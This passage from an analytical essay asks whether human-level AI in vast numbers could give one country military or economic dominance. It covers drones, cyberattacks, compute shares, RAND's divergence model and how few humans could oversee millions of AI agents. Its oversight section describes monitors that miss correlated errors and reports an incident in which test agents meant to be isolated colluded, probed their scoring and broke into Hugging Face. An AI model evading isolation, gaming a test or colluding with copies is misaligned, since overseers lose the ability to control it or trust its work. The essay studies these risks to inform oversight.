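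Biddle argues that since the First World War successful armies have survived modern firepower by spreading out, using cover and suppressing enemy fire while they move. Better weapons achieve surprisingly little against armies that fight this way. An army without these skills loses its troops before their numbers can make a difference. Lanchester's square law assumes that every soldier can see and shoot every enemy soldier, which a competent army prevents.

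This objection is a strong reason not to use the equations to forecast wars, but it gives less support to the view that a quality cap would keep military change slow. Fighting the way Biddle describes is a human skill, and most armies are short of it because good training takes years and experienced soldiers leave or die. The owner of one well-trained AI could put a copy in every vehicle. If this skill decides battles, supplying it in bulk might change the military balance more than Lanchester's laws predict.

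Human commanders would still decide how to organise the machines, and they can do it badly. Tsiporah Fried, writing for the Hudson Institute, says Russia at first kept its drones in specialised units with few links to front-line battalions, which made the system rigid and slow to react.

### What drones have done in Ukraine

Ukraine makes and launches about 4 million drones a year, while the US Army buys 50,000, according to the NDTV opinion column *America's Battlefield Dominance Is Under Serious Threat*. Ukraine has almost no conventional navy, but its drone boats, at about $300,000 each, have sunk 13 Russian vessels. RUSI credits them, along with deception and persistence, with forcing Russia's Black Sea fleet to disperse. On land, Xen and Creedican report that ground robots now do the vast majority of supply and evacuation in a zone more than 9 to 15 km deep, where sending crewed vehicles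 is not worth the risk.

Cheap drones also strain defences. According to the NDTV column, a Patriot interceptor costs about $4 million and an Iranian Shahed drone between $7,000 and $35,000, so an interceptor costs at least 114 times as much as a Shahed. The United States has used about half its stock of Patriots since it and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, and will need years to replace them. But in the same war, expensive American and Israeli aircraft flew more than 13,000 strikes with very few losses.

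None of this has given either side a decisive victory in Ukraine. Biddle argued in his 2023 essay *Back in the Trenches* (summarised by SIWPS, his institute at Columbia University) that both armies had adapted in ways that greatly reduced the effect of new equipment. CNAS's *Evolution Not Revolution* (2024) also found that innovation on both sides had kept drones from giving either army a decisive advantage. An article in War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, still held at the end of 2025 that drones had added tactical abilities without changing strategic outcomes.

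This evidence is more informative about drones than about numerical advantage. Both armies had huge numbers of drones, and Lanchester's laws also predict a long fight with heavy losses between equal forces. A war in which one side had ten times as many drones might go very differently. CNAS noted in 2024 that people still piloted most of the drones and that few were networked together, so the war has tested AI pilots even less than it has tested numerical advantage. Xen and Creedican say that autonomy and the first forms of swarming are only now reaching ordinary units.

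Analysts disagree about what would happen if drone swarms worked. Jensen (2026), in *The Art of Swarming*, argues that cheap sensors and long-range weapons have made massing troops deadly, and that drone swarms could make attacking practical again if commanders clearly understood how to use them. Salinas and LeVay (2026), in *Is the Age of Drones Really the Age of Poor Maneuver?*, suspect that drones dominate the battlefield because the armies on it manoeuvre badly. If so, the same swarm would have more trouble stopping a better-trained army.

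### Compute in the data centre and on the battlefield

Two armies that both kept to a quality cap would have equally good AI, so compute would largely decide how many AI workers each could run. Captain Kyle Dotterrer of the Army Cyber Institute reaches a similar conclusion without assuming a cap. In an article for West Point's Modern War Institute, he argues that no country can keep a lead in AI quality for long, because researchers publish their methods and rivals copy them within weeks or months. He estimates that freely downloadable models are about three months behind the best ones. In his view, military advantage therefore depends on compute, people who can fit a model to a military task, and how quickly an armed force adopts it.

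Dotterrer says that the United States has over 4,000 data centres to China's roughly 400, and that its large cloud companies spend five times as much as China's. China has more than twice the electricity generating capacity and is adding to it fifteen times faster.

He also points out that compute in a data centre may be useless at the front. Ships, aircraft and forward bases often have poor communications or none, so their AI has to run on whatever hardware they carry. Small drones can hardly spare the estimated 440 watts needed to match a human brain, so they would probably carry simpler software, good enough to steer towards a tank, with the human-level systems further back. The enemy could then jam the link between them.

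### Many skilled hackers at once

A larger workforce could affect cyber operations first, because they need no vehicles and little physical production. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, gives three reasons why cyberattacks have seldom had broad and lasting effects on a war or a rival state: attackers can't predict the effects well, secrecy rules hinder them, and they can't assemble enough experts to run sophisticated attacks on a large scale. He considers the lack of experts the most important reason and expects AI to relieve it more than the other two.

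Irregular, an AI security firm, found that leading models solved almost none of its expert-level offensive security challenges until mid-2025 but 60% by late autumn, according to Just Security. A state with a few hundred experts has to choose its targets carefully. If it could run 100,000 AI operators of the same quality, it could attempt long campaigns against thousands of organisations at once. A cap at expert level would not prevent this, though a cap at the level of the median person probably would.

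A test has no defenders to notice the intruder, however, and defenders can copy AI workers too. Maschmeyer (2026) expects AI to help defence more, because it is good at detection and poor at deception. The RAND study reaches a similar conclusion about the long run, since AI could help programmers remove flaws before they release software, although attackers will always get into some networks. Attackers could still gain an advantage at first, because a hospital or a water company may take years to replace old systems, while an attacker could use a new model on the day it appeared.

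Past cyberattacks have done modest damage. In Transformer's *AI cyberrisk might be a bit overhyped*, John Halstead of the Centre for the Governance of AI notes that NotPetya, potentially the costliest cyberattack in history, did about $10 billion of damage. But if a shortage of experts kept attacks rare, the historical record is a poor guide to a world without that shortage. A thousand attacks as costly as NotPetya in one year would do $10 trillion of damage, nearly a tenth of world output. Attackers probably could not find a thousand such openings, especially since every large attack prompts other organisations to repair the same weakness.

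### Procurement, supply and countermeasures

Armed forces often adopt new technology slowly even when they can afford it. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler 2026) identifies eight bottlenecks to adoption, using autonomous drones as the example. Paul Scharre (2026) of the Center for a New American Security blames rigid bureaucracies, slow purchasing and military cultures that resist uncomfortable change. The Pentagon now requires its forces to adopt the best commercial models within 30 days of release. According to an article on War on the Rocks, adoption will nevertheless stay within a few keen offices unless the Pentagon also builds up its policies, workforce and infrastructure.

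These delays depend on how urgent the need is. According to the NDTV column, the US Army's drone purchases should rise from 50,000 a year to 340,000 in 2027. That is almost a sevenfold increase, but the 2027 total would still be less than a tenth of what Ukraine produces while fighting for its survival. Slow procurement may therefore hold back an army for a decade in peacetime but only a year or two in wartime.

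A new copy of an AI pilot needs no training, but officers have to learn what the machines can do. Dotterrer writes that the US Army sends promising officers to study AI and then promotes them less often than their colleagues, partly because they are studying during years when they should hold other posts.

Supply would limit a robotic force for longer. Xen and Creedican imagine a battalion that can operate 50 to 100 crewless systems at once and keeps thousands more in stock, because even reusable ones seldom survive more than a few missions. If the battalion flew 100 drones on two missions a day each, and each drone lasted five missions, it would need 40 replacements a day. A hundred such battalions would need 120,000 drones a month, along with batteries, explosives and the trucks or robots to deliver them.

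Opponents also adapt to drones. The Hoover Institution describes armoured vehicles with steel mesh screens, explosive armour, active protection and their own jammers. The Lowy Institute's *Uncrewed Systems and the Transformation of U.S. Warfighting Capacity* adds that such defences have lagged behind drones, so numbers may matter most early in a war. Better AI would defeat only some of these countermeasures. An AI pilot on board can keep a drone flying after jamming cuts its radio link, but it can't get the drone through a steel screen.

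### Shifting the balance is easier than disarming a nuclear power

A country that gained a tenfold advantage in drones, ships and aircraft might win almost any conventional battle and still not dare to invade a country with nuclear weapons. To disarm that country, the attacker would have to destroy nearly all of its nuclear weapons before it could launch them. Lanchester's laws are of little use here, because a government that loses a battle can still launch the missiles it has left.

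The arithmetic is severe. If an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, and the chances are independent, the chance of destroying all of them is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

If an attacker has an independent 95% chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, its chance of destroying them all is about 0.6%. Sending more drones at each launcher helps when the attacker knows where the launchers are. Three drones per launcher, each with an independent 90% chance of success, give a 99.9% chance of destroying any one launcher and about a 90% chance of destroying all 100. The attacker would still face about a one in ten chance of nuclear retaliation, even if the defender waited for the attack to finish before firing.

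Aircraft on the ground are the easiest part of a nuclear force to attack. The Irregular Warfare Center's *Six Key Lessons from Ukraine Drone War* reports that drones have destroyed nuclear-capable bombers at an air base. Russia still had its missiles and submarines after the attack.

Submarines at sea are much harder targets, because the attacker has to find them first. The Atlantic covers about 85 million square kilometres. If sensor drones were spread evenly over it and each could detect a submarine within 5 km, covering the whole ocean would take roughly 1.1 million drones, or 27 million if the range were 1 km. No navy has anything like that many today, but an economy that had been doubling its factories every two years for a decade or more might be able to build them. The defender could respond by destroying sensors, sending out decoys or building quieter submarines.

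RAND's *Strategic competition in the age of AI* lists AI's effect on the stability of nuclear deterrence as a concern. A government might worry about its submarines well before anyone could reliably find them, and respond by building more warheads or by preparing to launch sooner.

Nuclear deterrence also leaves a lot of room for the balance of conventional forces to change. It has not prevented a long war between Russia and Ukraine, or Ukrainian attacks on Russian bombers. A country with neither nuclear weapons nor an ally willing to use them on its behalf would have much less protection against a neighbour with ten times as many drones, even if the AI flying them was no better than a human pilot.

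## When a lead in compute becomes lasting dominance

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect national power to depend on how capable a country's AI systems are and how many chips it has to run them. If every country kept to a quality cap, only the number of chips would differ, for both economies and armies. A country with seven times as many chips as its rival could run seven times as many AI workers.

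### Who has the chips

The United States has roughly a sevenfold lead over China in AI compute. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. An earlier Epoch AI estimate gave China 15% in May 2025, but it counted only chips in large clusters, so the two figures don't show that China's share has fallen.

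Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the world's total AI computing capacity at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. Applying Epoch AI's figures for each country's share gives about 12 million for the United States and 1.7 million for China. If matching a human brain takes 0.6 of an H100, as Erdil and Besiroglu's figures imply, the United States could run about 20 million copies of a human-level system and China about 3 million, provided the chips did nothing else.

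The American lead in compute looks much smaller when measured in time. World AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, and at that rate it grows sevenfold in about 20 months. If Chinese and American compute both grew at that rate, China would reach today's American total in about 20 months, but the United States would still have seven times as much as China.

The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, but China still gets some through approved sales and smuggling. In December 2025 the White House let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, according to Dotterrer's article for the Modern War Institute. At the time, eighteen of the world's twenty largest clusters relied mainly on chips of the same generation. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had also brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of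 2025, or about a third of the country's compute. That estimate is very uncertain, ranging from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

China would find it hard to replace foreign chips with its own. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1% as much by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes instead that China's share of world compute will rise from about 11% to 15% by 2031, which would still leave the United States with a large lead.

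### Can anyone stay ahead for long enough?

Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead in technology and other resources large enough to achieve "complete world domination". People usually imagine one project gaining this advantage because its AI improves itself too fast for anyone else to respond. A quality cap would prevent that. In 2019 Daniel Kokotajlo, who now runs the AI Futures Project, argued that someone could gain such an advantage even if progress was gradual and spread across many projects.

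His argument starts from the Industrial Revolution. Before it, a country thirty years ahead of its rivals in technology probably could not have conquered them all, but afterwards it probably could have. If AI makes progress ten to a hundred times faster, thirty years of progress would take between four months and three years. Companies often have technological leads of that length today. One of them might keep its discoveries secret for a few years and become able to take over the world.

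Kokotajlo later rejected a central step in this argument. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he explains that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. A company with a hundred secret ideas is a year ahead if its rivals find a hundred ideas a year, but only about five weeks ahead if they find a thousand. He compares the projects to two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If most of the leader's progress comes from discoveries that everyone can use, its lead in time shrinks.

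He still thought a decisive advantage was possible, for example if a single company did 30% of the research that mattered. He also quoted Christiano as agreeing that a major power might pull ahead of the others and eventually win a war easily, though Christiano doubted a company could.

Chips are harder to copy than ideas, but a lead in compute does not necessarily widen. If both countries' compute grows 3.3-fold a year, the United States keeps seven times as much as the other country, a lead of 20 months. That lead becomes lasting dominance only if being ahead makes the leader grow faster than the follower.

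### RAND's model of a lead that feeds on itself

*Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report (Sytsma, 2026), works out when a lead in compute would become lasting dominance. It defines a decisive economic advantage as a lead that the economy's own feedback loops keep widening until the follower has no realistic policy for catching up in time. This advantage gives the leader the capacity to dominate, whether or not the leader wants to use it.

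The model has a leader and a follower, each a country or a bloc. It tracks the gaps between them in technology (x), in how widely they have deployed AI (z) and in hardware (h). Each gap is the logarithm of a ratio, so a gap of zero means the two are equal, and doubling a gap squares the ratio. For example, a twofold lead becomes fourfold when the gap doubles once and sixteenfold when it doubles again.

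The leader begins with a head start that lasts between three months and two years. Once the head start has faded, and as long as there is enough hardware, the gaps change according to

dx/dt = λx · x + β · z

dz/dt = ρ · x + λz · z

| Symbol | Meaning | Range Sytsma tried |
|---|---|---|
| λx | How fast a technology lead shrinks by itself (negative) or grows by itself (positive) | −0.30 to 0.50 |
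| λz | How fast a deployment lead shrinks by itself | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λh | How fast a hardware lead shrinks by itself | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | How much wider deployment improves technology | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much better technology widens deployment | 0 to 1 |
| μ | How much extra income adds to hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |

If λx is positive, a better-equipped laboratory improves its technology faster simply because it is ahead. This is the model's version of an intelligence explosion, and it widens the gaps regardless of the other values in the table.

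The gaps can also widen when both leads would shrink by themselves. The technology gap grows if deployment adds to it faster than it shrinks, which requires z/x to be above −λx/β. The deployment gap grows if z/x is below −ρ/λz. Both can happen at once only if

βρ > λx · λz

Firms learn how to improve AI by using it, and as it improves, it becomes worth using more. Sytsma calls this loop the development flywheel. The leader's advantage grows if the loop adds to it faster than imitation and market saturation shrink it.

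For example, if λx = −0.15 and λz = −0.2, a technology gap would halve in about four and a half years without the flywheel, and a deployment gap in about three and a half. The product of λx and λz is 0.03, so the gaps widen if βρ is above 0.03.

| β and ρ | βρ | Yearly change in the gaps | Time for a twofold income lead to become fourfold | Time for it to become a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
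| 0.1 each | 0.01 | −7% | Never | Never |
| 0.2 each | 0.04 | +2.7% | 26 years | 71 years |
| 0.5 each | 0.25 | +38% | 2 years | 6 years |

With β and ρ both at 0.2, the leader meets the condition for a decisive economic advantage, but a government would hardly notice the difference within a decade. With both at 0.5, the follower would have only a few years to respond. Sytsma says nobody has evidence for the values of β and ρ, so he tries the full range from 0 to 1. The flywheel condition is therefore more useful for showing what to measure than for predicting the outcome.

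### When hardware runs short

The table assumes that the leader always has enough chips, data centres and electricity for the AI it wants to use. When it doesn't, it learns only from the systems it can actually run, so h replaces z in the first equation. Hardware then depends on income, because a richer country can afford to build more of it:

dh/dt = λh · h + μ · y

Here y is the income gap, which equals x + h if investment responds quickly. The leader now pulls away if

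βμ > λx · (λh + μ)

A shortage of hardware slows the leader down, but it can also protect the lead. The leader earns more, so it builds more data centres, runs more AI, learns more from it and earns more again. The follower needs the same expensive hardware and has less money to buy it.

With β at 0.5, λx at −0.15 and λh at −0.2, the gaps widen only if μ is above about 0.046, which Sytsma equates with a country putting an extra 4.6% of its output into AI hardware each year. He considers values from 0.3%, close to what the world was spending on cloud computing in late 2025, to 10%, which he compares to a wartime effort. At 10%, a twofold income lead would become fourfold in about seven years.

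If investment responds slowly to higher productivity, the income gap takes longer to appear. But when hardware is plentiful, slow investment cannot stop a technology gap that is already self-reinforcing.

### Half the simulations end in a hundredfold lead

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from these ranges. In about half of them, the leader's income after twenty years was at least a hundred times the follower's. To reach that gap, the leader has to grow about 26 percentage points faster than the follower every year. In a fifth of the simulations, the gap was closing. The rest counted as diverging, but the leader was on average only 30% richer, which is too small a lead to call dominance.

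A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but barely changed how often the follower eventually caught up. With fast investment, the share of cases with a hundredfold lead rose from 46% after a three-month head start to 62% after a two-year one, while the share in which the follower caught up stayed near 20%.

Of the 2,024 hundredfold leads, 1,942 involved an intelligence explosion. The hardware loop accounted for 80 more and the flywheel alone for only two, partly because a leader that deploys AI fast enough to turn the flywheel soon runs short of hardware. Sytsma concludes that an intelligence explosion is sufficient but not necessary for a decisive economic advantage.

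The overall shares depend heavily on the range he chose for λx. He drew it evenly between −0.30 and 0.50, so about five-eighths of the simulations began by assuming an intelligence explosion. It is fairer to look at these separately from the rest. The counts below are estimates, except for those in the first row.

| After twenty years | About 2,500 simulations with an intelligence explosion | About 1,500 without one |
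|---|---|---|
| At least a hundredfold lead | 1,942 (78%) | 82 (5%) |
| Smaller lead, but growing | 560 (22%) | 570 (38%) |
| Gap closing | None | 840 (56%) |

The upper limit for λx is also doubtful. Sytsma bases it on a calculation that automated AI research might add about 0.5 a year to the technology gap, after allowing for imitation. Adding a fixed 0.5 each year would multiply the leader's advantage by about 1.7 a year. In the model, however, a λx of 0.5 makes the gap grow by 50% or more a year, so the advantage is multiplied by a larger factor each year. The mistake affects the speed more than the conclusion, because even the fixed addition would produce a hundredfold technology lead in about nine years if nothing closed it.

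### What a cap would change in the model

Sytsma does not consider a quality cap, so its effect has to be inferred from his equations. The clearest effect is that AI could no longer design ever cleverer AI, and such design is the main reason he gives for a positive λx. Without a positive λx, the simulations look like the right-hand column of the table, where the follower usually catches up and a hundredfold lead is rare. In this model a cap therefore does much to prevent dominance, even if it does less to slow growth.

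If "technology" means only the quality of AI systems, β is zero once they reach the cap, because learning from deployment can no longer improve them. The flywheel condition then becomes 0 > λx · λz, which is impossible when λx and λz are both negative. The hardware condition can hold only if μ > −λh, meaning reinvestment builds a hardware lead faster than the lead wears away. This is true only in a tiny corner of Sytsma's range, which appears because he gives the upper limit of λh as −0.10 in one place and −0.09 in another. The stability conditions in his appendix lead to the same requirement when investment is slow.

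But Sytsma also describes technology as anything that raises the output of a worker, human or AI. This broader meaning fits his equations better, because x multiplies the output of human and AI labour alike. Factories that employ millions of capped AI workers would still, with experience, waste less material and build cheaper chips. A cap would therefore leave β above zero, and both conditions could hold with the same numbers as in the earlier examples.

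His flywheel example shows that human-quality AI is enough, in principle, for the leader to pull away. In the example, AI workers are as productive as people and every lead shrinks by itself at 20% a year, but β and ρ are both 0.9. Over twenty years, the leader still gets about as far ahead as in his example of an intelligence explosion.

The model may also leave out a danger that a cap would allow. The software loop, in which AI researchers make AI workers cheaper, could let a lead in deployment grow by itself, which would make λz positive. Sytsma tests only negative values of λz. If the loop accelerated, a capped leader could pull away in the number of its AI workers, as an uncapped leader might in their quality.

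The model could also err in the other direction, because it assumes that AI can replace human labour perfectly. If it can't, extra AI workers may not add much output. In the earlier bottleneck example, with σ at 0.5, a country doing seventy times today's amount of AI work would produce only 1.7 times as much as a country doing ten times today's amount. The same sevenfold lead would make even less difference to output as AI became more plentiful.

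In an appendix to the report, Sytsma allows AI to replace people imperfectly and finds that a decisive advantage remains possible. Sytsma also concludes that extra AI matters more for output as AI spreads, but the formula gives that result only if σ is above 1. With σ below 1, extra AI matters less as AI spreads. If the bottleneck view is correct and σ is below 1, a lead in compute will be worth much less than the model implies until the leader can also automate the physical work.

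The income gap is also measured per person. China has about four times as many people as the United States, so a hundredfold American lead in income per person would be about a 25-fold lead in total output. That would still be overwhelming, but if the lead per person were much smaller, the difference in population could decide which country had more to spend on its armed forces.

### Could one country outgrow all the others?

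A country could also become dominant without anyone attacking or threatening it. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson considers what happens if growth keeps accelerating because output pays for more AI workers and robots. Larger economies then grow faster than smaller ones. His simple version, without trade or imitation, is

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k · Y₀ · t)

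where Y₀ is a country's starting output and k is the same for everyone. As an illustration, suppose that one country starts with 60% of world output and the rest of the world with 40%, and that k makes them grow at first by about 10% and 7% a year.

| Year | Leader's output | Everyone else's output | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 5 | 120 | 60 | 67% |
| 9 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
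| 9.9 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

For most of the decade, the leader is only somewhat further ahead than when it started. Nearly all the widening comes at the end, when growth is so fast that the formula can hardly still apply. A country that hit physical limits in the ninth year would be very powerful, but it would not have outgrown everyone else.

Davidson thinks trade raises the share of world output a country needs for lasting dominance. If the United States has a quarter of world output and the other countries trade with one another, they form the larger economy and outgrow it. The leader therefore needs more than half, alone or with allies. He thinks a lead in AI could take the United States to about 70%, if its position improved as much as Britain's did during the Industrial Revolution. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

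One country also could not easily do without the others, since no country makes everything that advanced industry needs. Davidson replies that a leading country might accept a temporary loss of output to gain dominance later, or might separate its economy gradually.

He finds imitation the most convincing objection. Followers can copy what the leader had to discover, and the leader's own companies would help them do it. American AI systems would be more valuable with access to the world's factories and workers, most of which are outside the United States. An American AI system might therefore tell German workers how to build robots in a German factory. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country could outgrow the world only with a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. This would most likely happen if the United States and its allies extended their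 controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized power might also try.

A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* expects much less imitation, because once AI systems do the research, no people will know the important secrets and spies will have nobody to recruit. The commenter thinks even a small country could then outgrow everyone else if it had a long enough head start in an intelligence explosion and other countries neither attacked it nor cut off its trade.

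A cap weakens this reply. AI researchers of human quality might keep secrets better than people, but they would have no obvious advantage over a rival's AI hackers of the same quality. Their inventions would also have to leave the laboratory to be of much use, and a competitor can buy a robot and take it apart to see how it works. A capped leader would probably have to rely more on its larger supply of chips and factories than on secret knowledge.

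### Racing for chips

A cap would remove one reason to race, the fear that a rival will suddenly produce a superintelligent system. Countries would still race for chips, and might do so more intensely because chips would matter more. A buildup of chips would be easier to detect than a better algorithm, which can be hidden on a disk, because a country would have trouble hiding a thousand large data centres and their power stations.

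The country with fewer chips would also have the stronger motive to break the cap. If it had a seventh as many chips as its rival, it could catch up by making each AI copy seven times as productive. China might see a cap on quality alone as an agreement to stay behind, unless it came with limits on American compute.

Fear of falling behind can also lead to war. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed a preventive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union to stop its rise. In the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. A government that expected a rival to gain permanent dominance through AI might likewise consider a preventive attack.

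This would seem more urgent if waiting made it much harder to respond. Sytsma tested this with two packages of measures that the follower could use once the leader was five times as rich. "Full-stack denial" restricts the leader's chips and investment and slows its research, while "ecosystem containment" discourages other countries from using the leader's AI. The table shows how often each prevented a hundredfold lead.

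| Measures | With an intelligence explosion | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3% | 30% |
| Medium denial | 6% | 68% |
| Strong denial | 12% | 93% |
| Strong containment | 1% | 19% |

In the model, a follower that expects an intelligence explosion has a strong reason to act early, since even strong denial usually fails once the leader is five times as rich. Without an explosion, strong denial works nearly as well later as earlier. By ruling out an explosion, a cap could therefore reduce the pressure to strike first. This is the model's most hopeful result for supporters of a cap, but the right-hand column comes from only about 80 simulations. The model also represents the measures only as changes to its values, and the leader never retaliates.

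The follower may not be able to deny the leader anything, either. The United States has the most chips and is restricting sales to China, which has far fewer. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all leading AI chips, so an attack on Taiwan could hurt the United States badly. But Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to semiconductor supply disruptions.

### Deterrence by sabotage

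Hendrycks and colleagues think rival states can deter one another from seeking dominance through AI by threatening sabotage. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear age's mutual assured destruction. If one state makes a bid for dominance, others can disrupt its training runs with covert cyberattacks or, in the extreme, bomb its data centres. They believe the leading AI powers already deter one another in this way, though keeping the situation stable may take care. They recommend that governments make clear how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see what goes on inside them.

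Such threats might help to enforce a quality cap, because training a system far above human ability would probably be a large, distinct project that rivals could forbid and attack. The threats would not be very convincing against a growing lead in the number of AI workers. If a sevenfold lead becomes eightfold and then ninefold, it is hard to say which new data centre justifies an attack.

Sabotage would also have to be enormous to remove a lead in numbers. A single intrusion might ruin a training run, but to erase a sevenfold lead, an attacker would have to disable six-sevenths of the leader's AI chips and keep them disabled while the leader bought more. The leader could also retaliate. If the United States and China each destroyed a million H100-equivalents of the other's chips, China would lose more than half of its AI compute and the United States about 8%.

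A smaller attack could still slow the leader's growth, and a nuclear-armed follower can threaten more than sabotage. But an open attack on another nuclear power's data centres could start the war that deterrence is supposed to prevent. Sabotage seems better suited to stopping one dangerous project than to keeping two AI workforces the same size.

"AI 2040," a policy roadmap by Kokotajlo and others, proposes openness instead. According to Lawfare, it imagines the United States and China being extremely transparent about AI research so that neither has to race out of fear of what the other is doing. Under a cap, transparency could show each government that the other was not secretly building a superintelligence. It would also show China exactly how many more AI workers the United States could run.

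## Whether people can oversee AI workers who vastly outnumber them

Whoever runs the most AI workers still has to make sure they do what they should. Suppose a country has 100 million of them and employs 10,000 people as supervisors. Each supervisor is then responsible for 10,000 AI workers. An eight-hour day has 28,800 seconds, which leaves

28,800 ÷ 10,000 = 2.88 seconds

a day for each worker, or long enough to read about a dozen words.

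Checking work is usually quicker than doing it. If a supervisor can check a day's work in a tenth of a day, the 10,000 supervisors can cover 100,000 AI workers, a thousandth of the total. Checking everything would take 10 million supervisors, or one for every ten workers, which is about the ratio of managers to workers in an ordinary firm. A large country could find that many people, but if falling costs let the AI workforce quadruple every year, as in the earlier projection for a fixed budget, it would need 160 million supervisors after two years, nearly the whole American workforce.

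So people will have to oversee a workforce of that size without reading most of its output. They can read a sample, rely on automatic checks, or have other AI systems check the work.

### Reading a sample

Tax inspectors don't audit everyone, and supervisors of AI could also choose work at random. If a fraction f of all work is faulty, the chance of finding at least one faulty piece among n is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

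Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, apply this to AI laboratories. They propose that independent auditors pick pieces of research and ask the people responsible to explain them without help from AI. If the people responsible for a quarter of the work don't understand it, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of catching at least one case. If the figure is 5%, the same chance requires 90 audits.

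The formula does not include the size of the workforce. Ninety checks provide as much information about 100 million AI workers as about 10,000, so sampling works well for finding common faults. It works especially well for a fault that every copy of a model always shows, because checking any one copy will reveal it.

Rare faults are much harder to catch. Suppose the 100 million workers finish a billion pieces of work a day, one in a million does serious harm, and each supervisor checks 20 pieces. The supervisors would have about an 18% chance of finding at least one of that day's 1,000 harmful pieces. They would need about 23 days to be 99% sure of finding one, and by then about 23,000 harmful pieces would have gone out. Sampling can show how often something goes wrong, but it misses nearly all the individual cases.

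It also assumes that future conditions will resemble present ones. Bodkin and colleagues' calculation treats failures as independent, but copies of one model may fail together. A million AI traders could work well for years and then all make the same mistake in the same hour of a market crash, and samples of their work from the calm years would not have revealed the problem.

### AI that checks AI

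Automatic checks, such as software tests or checks that accounts balance, can cover every piece of work, but they catch only the problems somebody thought to test for. No such test exists for a legal opinion or a plan for a military exercise, and only other AIs have enough time to review all the work of that kind.

Anthropic already supervises its own agents this way. About 30,000 of them were doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time in August 2026, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* An automatic monitor screens every action before the agent takes it. That month it examined more than a billion decisions and blocked about 21,000, or one in 47,000. Another system later checks the records and flags about 100,000 a week for further automatic review, of which about 50 reach a person.

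At the same rates, 100 million agents would send people about 167,000 cases a week. Shared among 10,000 human supervisors, that is about 17 each, a comfortable workload. AI supervisors can therefore reduce the number of cases to one that people can handle. It is unclear whether they pick the right cases, because the figures include only the problems the monitors caught, not those they missed.

The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports a retrospective test in which Anthropic's automated code review would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Catching a third is a real improvement, because those bugs had already got past whatever checks were in place at the time, but the review would still have missed about two-thirds of them.

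The obvious remedy is to add another layer of checking, and here it matters a great deal whether the checkers make the same mistakes. If each misses a fraction p of harmful work and the correlation between their misses is ρ, both miss

p² + ρ · p · (1 − p)

Suppose each misses 10%. The table applies the earlier correlations, 0.80 for repeated answers from one model and 0.42 for different models of similar quality, to the 1,000 harmful pieces of work a day.

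| Checkers | Harmful pieces missed each day |
|---|---|
| One | 100 |
| Two with unrelated errors | 10 |
| Two different models | 48 |
| Two copies of one model | 82 |

Adding a second copy helps very little. Those correlations come from models answering questions, and checkers with different instructions or different information might do better. But the table understates the problem when the worker is also a copy of the checker, because the misunderstanding that caused the worker's mistake may also lead the checker to approve it.

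Long chains of AI managers lose information as well. If each manager had ten subordinates, three layers of AI managers would connect 10,000 people to 100 million workers. If each layer passed on 90% of what its superiors needed to know, about 73% would reach the people at the top. Human hierarchies also lose information, but some of it still gets out through rivals, gossip and leaks to newspapers. Copies of one model may provide few of these channels.

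*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes ways to measure whether oversight keeps up with automated research. In one, as Bodkin and colleagues describe it, testers tell an AI system to sabotage the research and see whether the usual checks catch it. This would directly measure how much sabotage the checks miss, at least for the kinds the testers think of.

### The Hugging Face incident

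In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cyberattack tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the incident. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

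The attack ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. According to OpenAI's incident report, OpenAI worked out on 20 July, nine days after the attack began, that its own agents were probably responsible. One person spending a minute on each message and file would have needed about 29 working weeks to review them all.

METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers. The incident was therefore not a bid for power, and because the agents were not capped, it is weak evidence of what human-quality hackers could do. It is better evidence about supervision. Twelve hundred agents are a tiny workforce compared with those considered in this section, and OpenAI had more than enough employees to watch them. Yet the copies cooperated without being told to, and OpenAI learned of the breach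 no sooner than the victim did. An agent running at a hundred times human speed, which a quality cap would allow, could do two and a half years of thinking in nine days.

### What reviewers did when the work tripled

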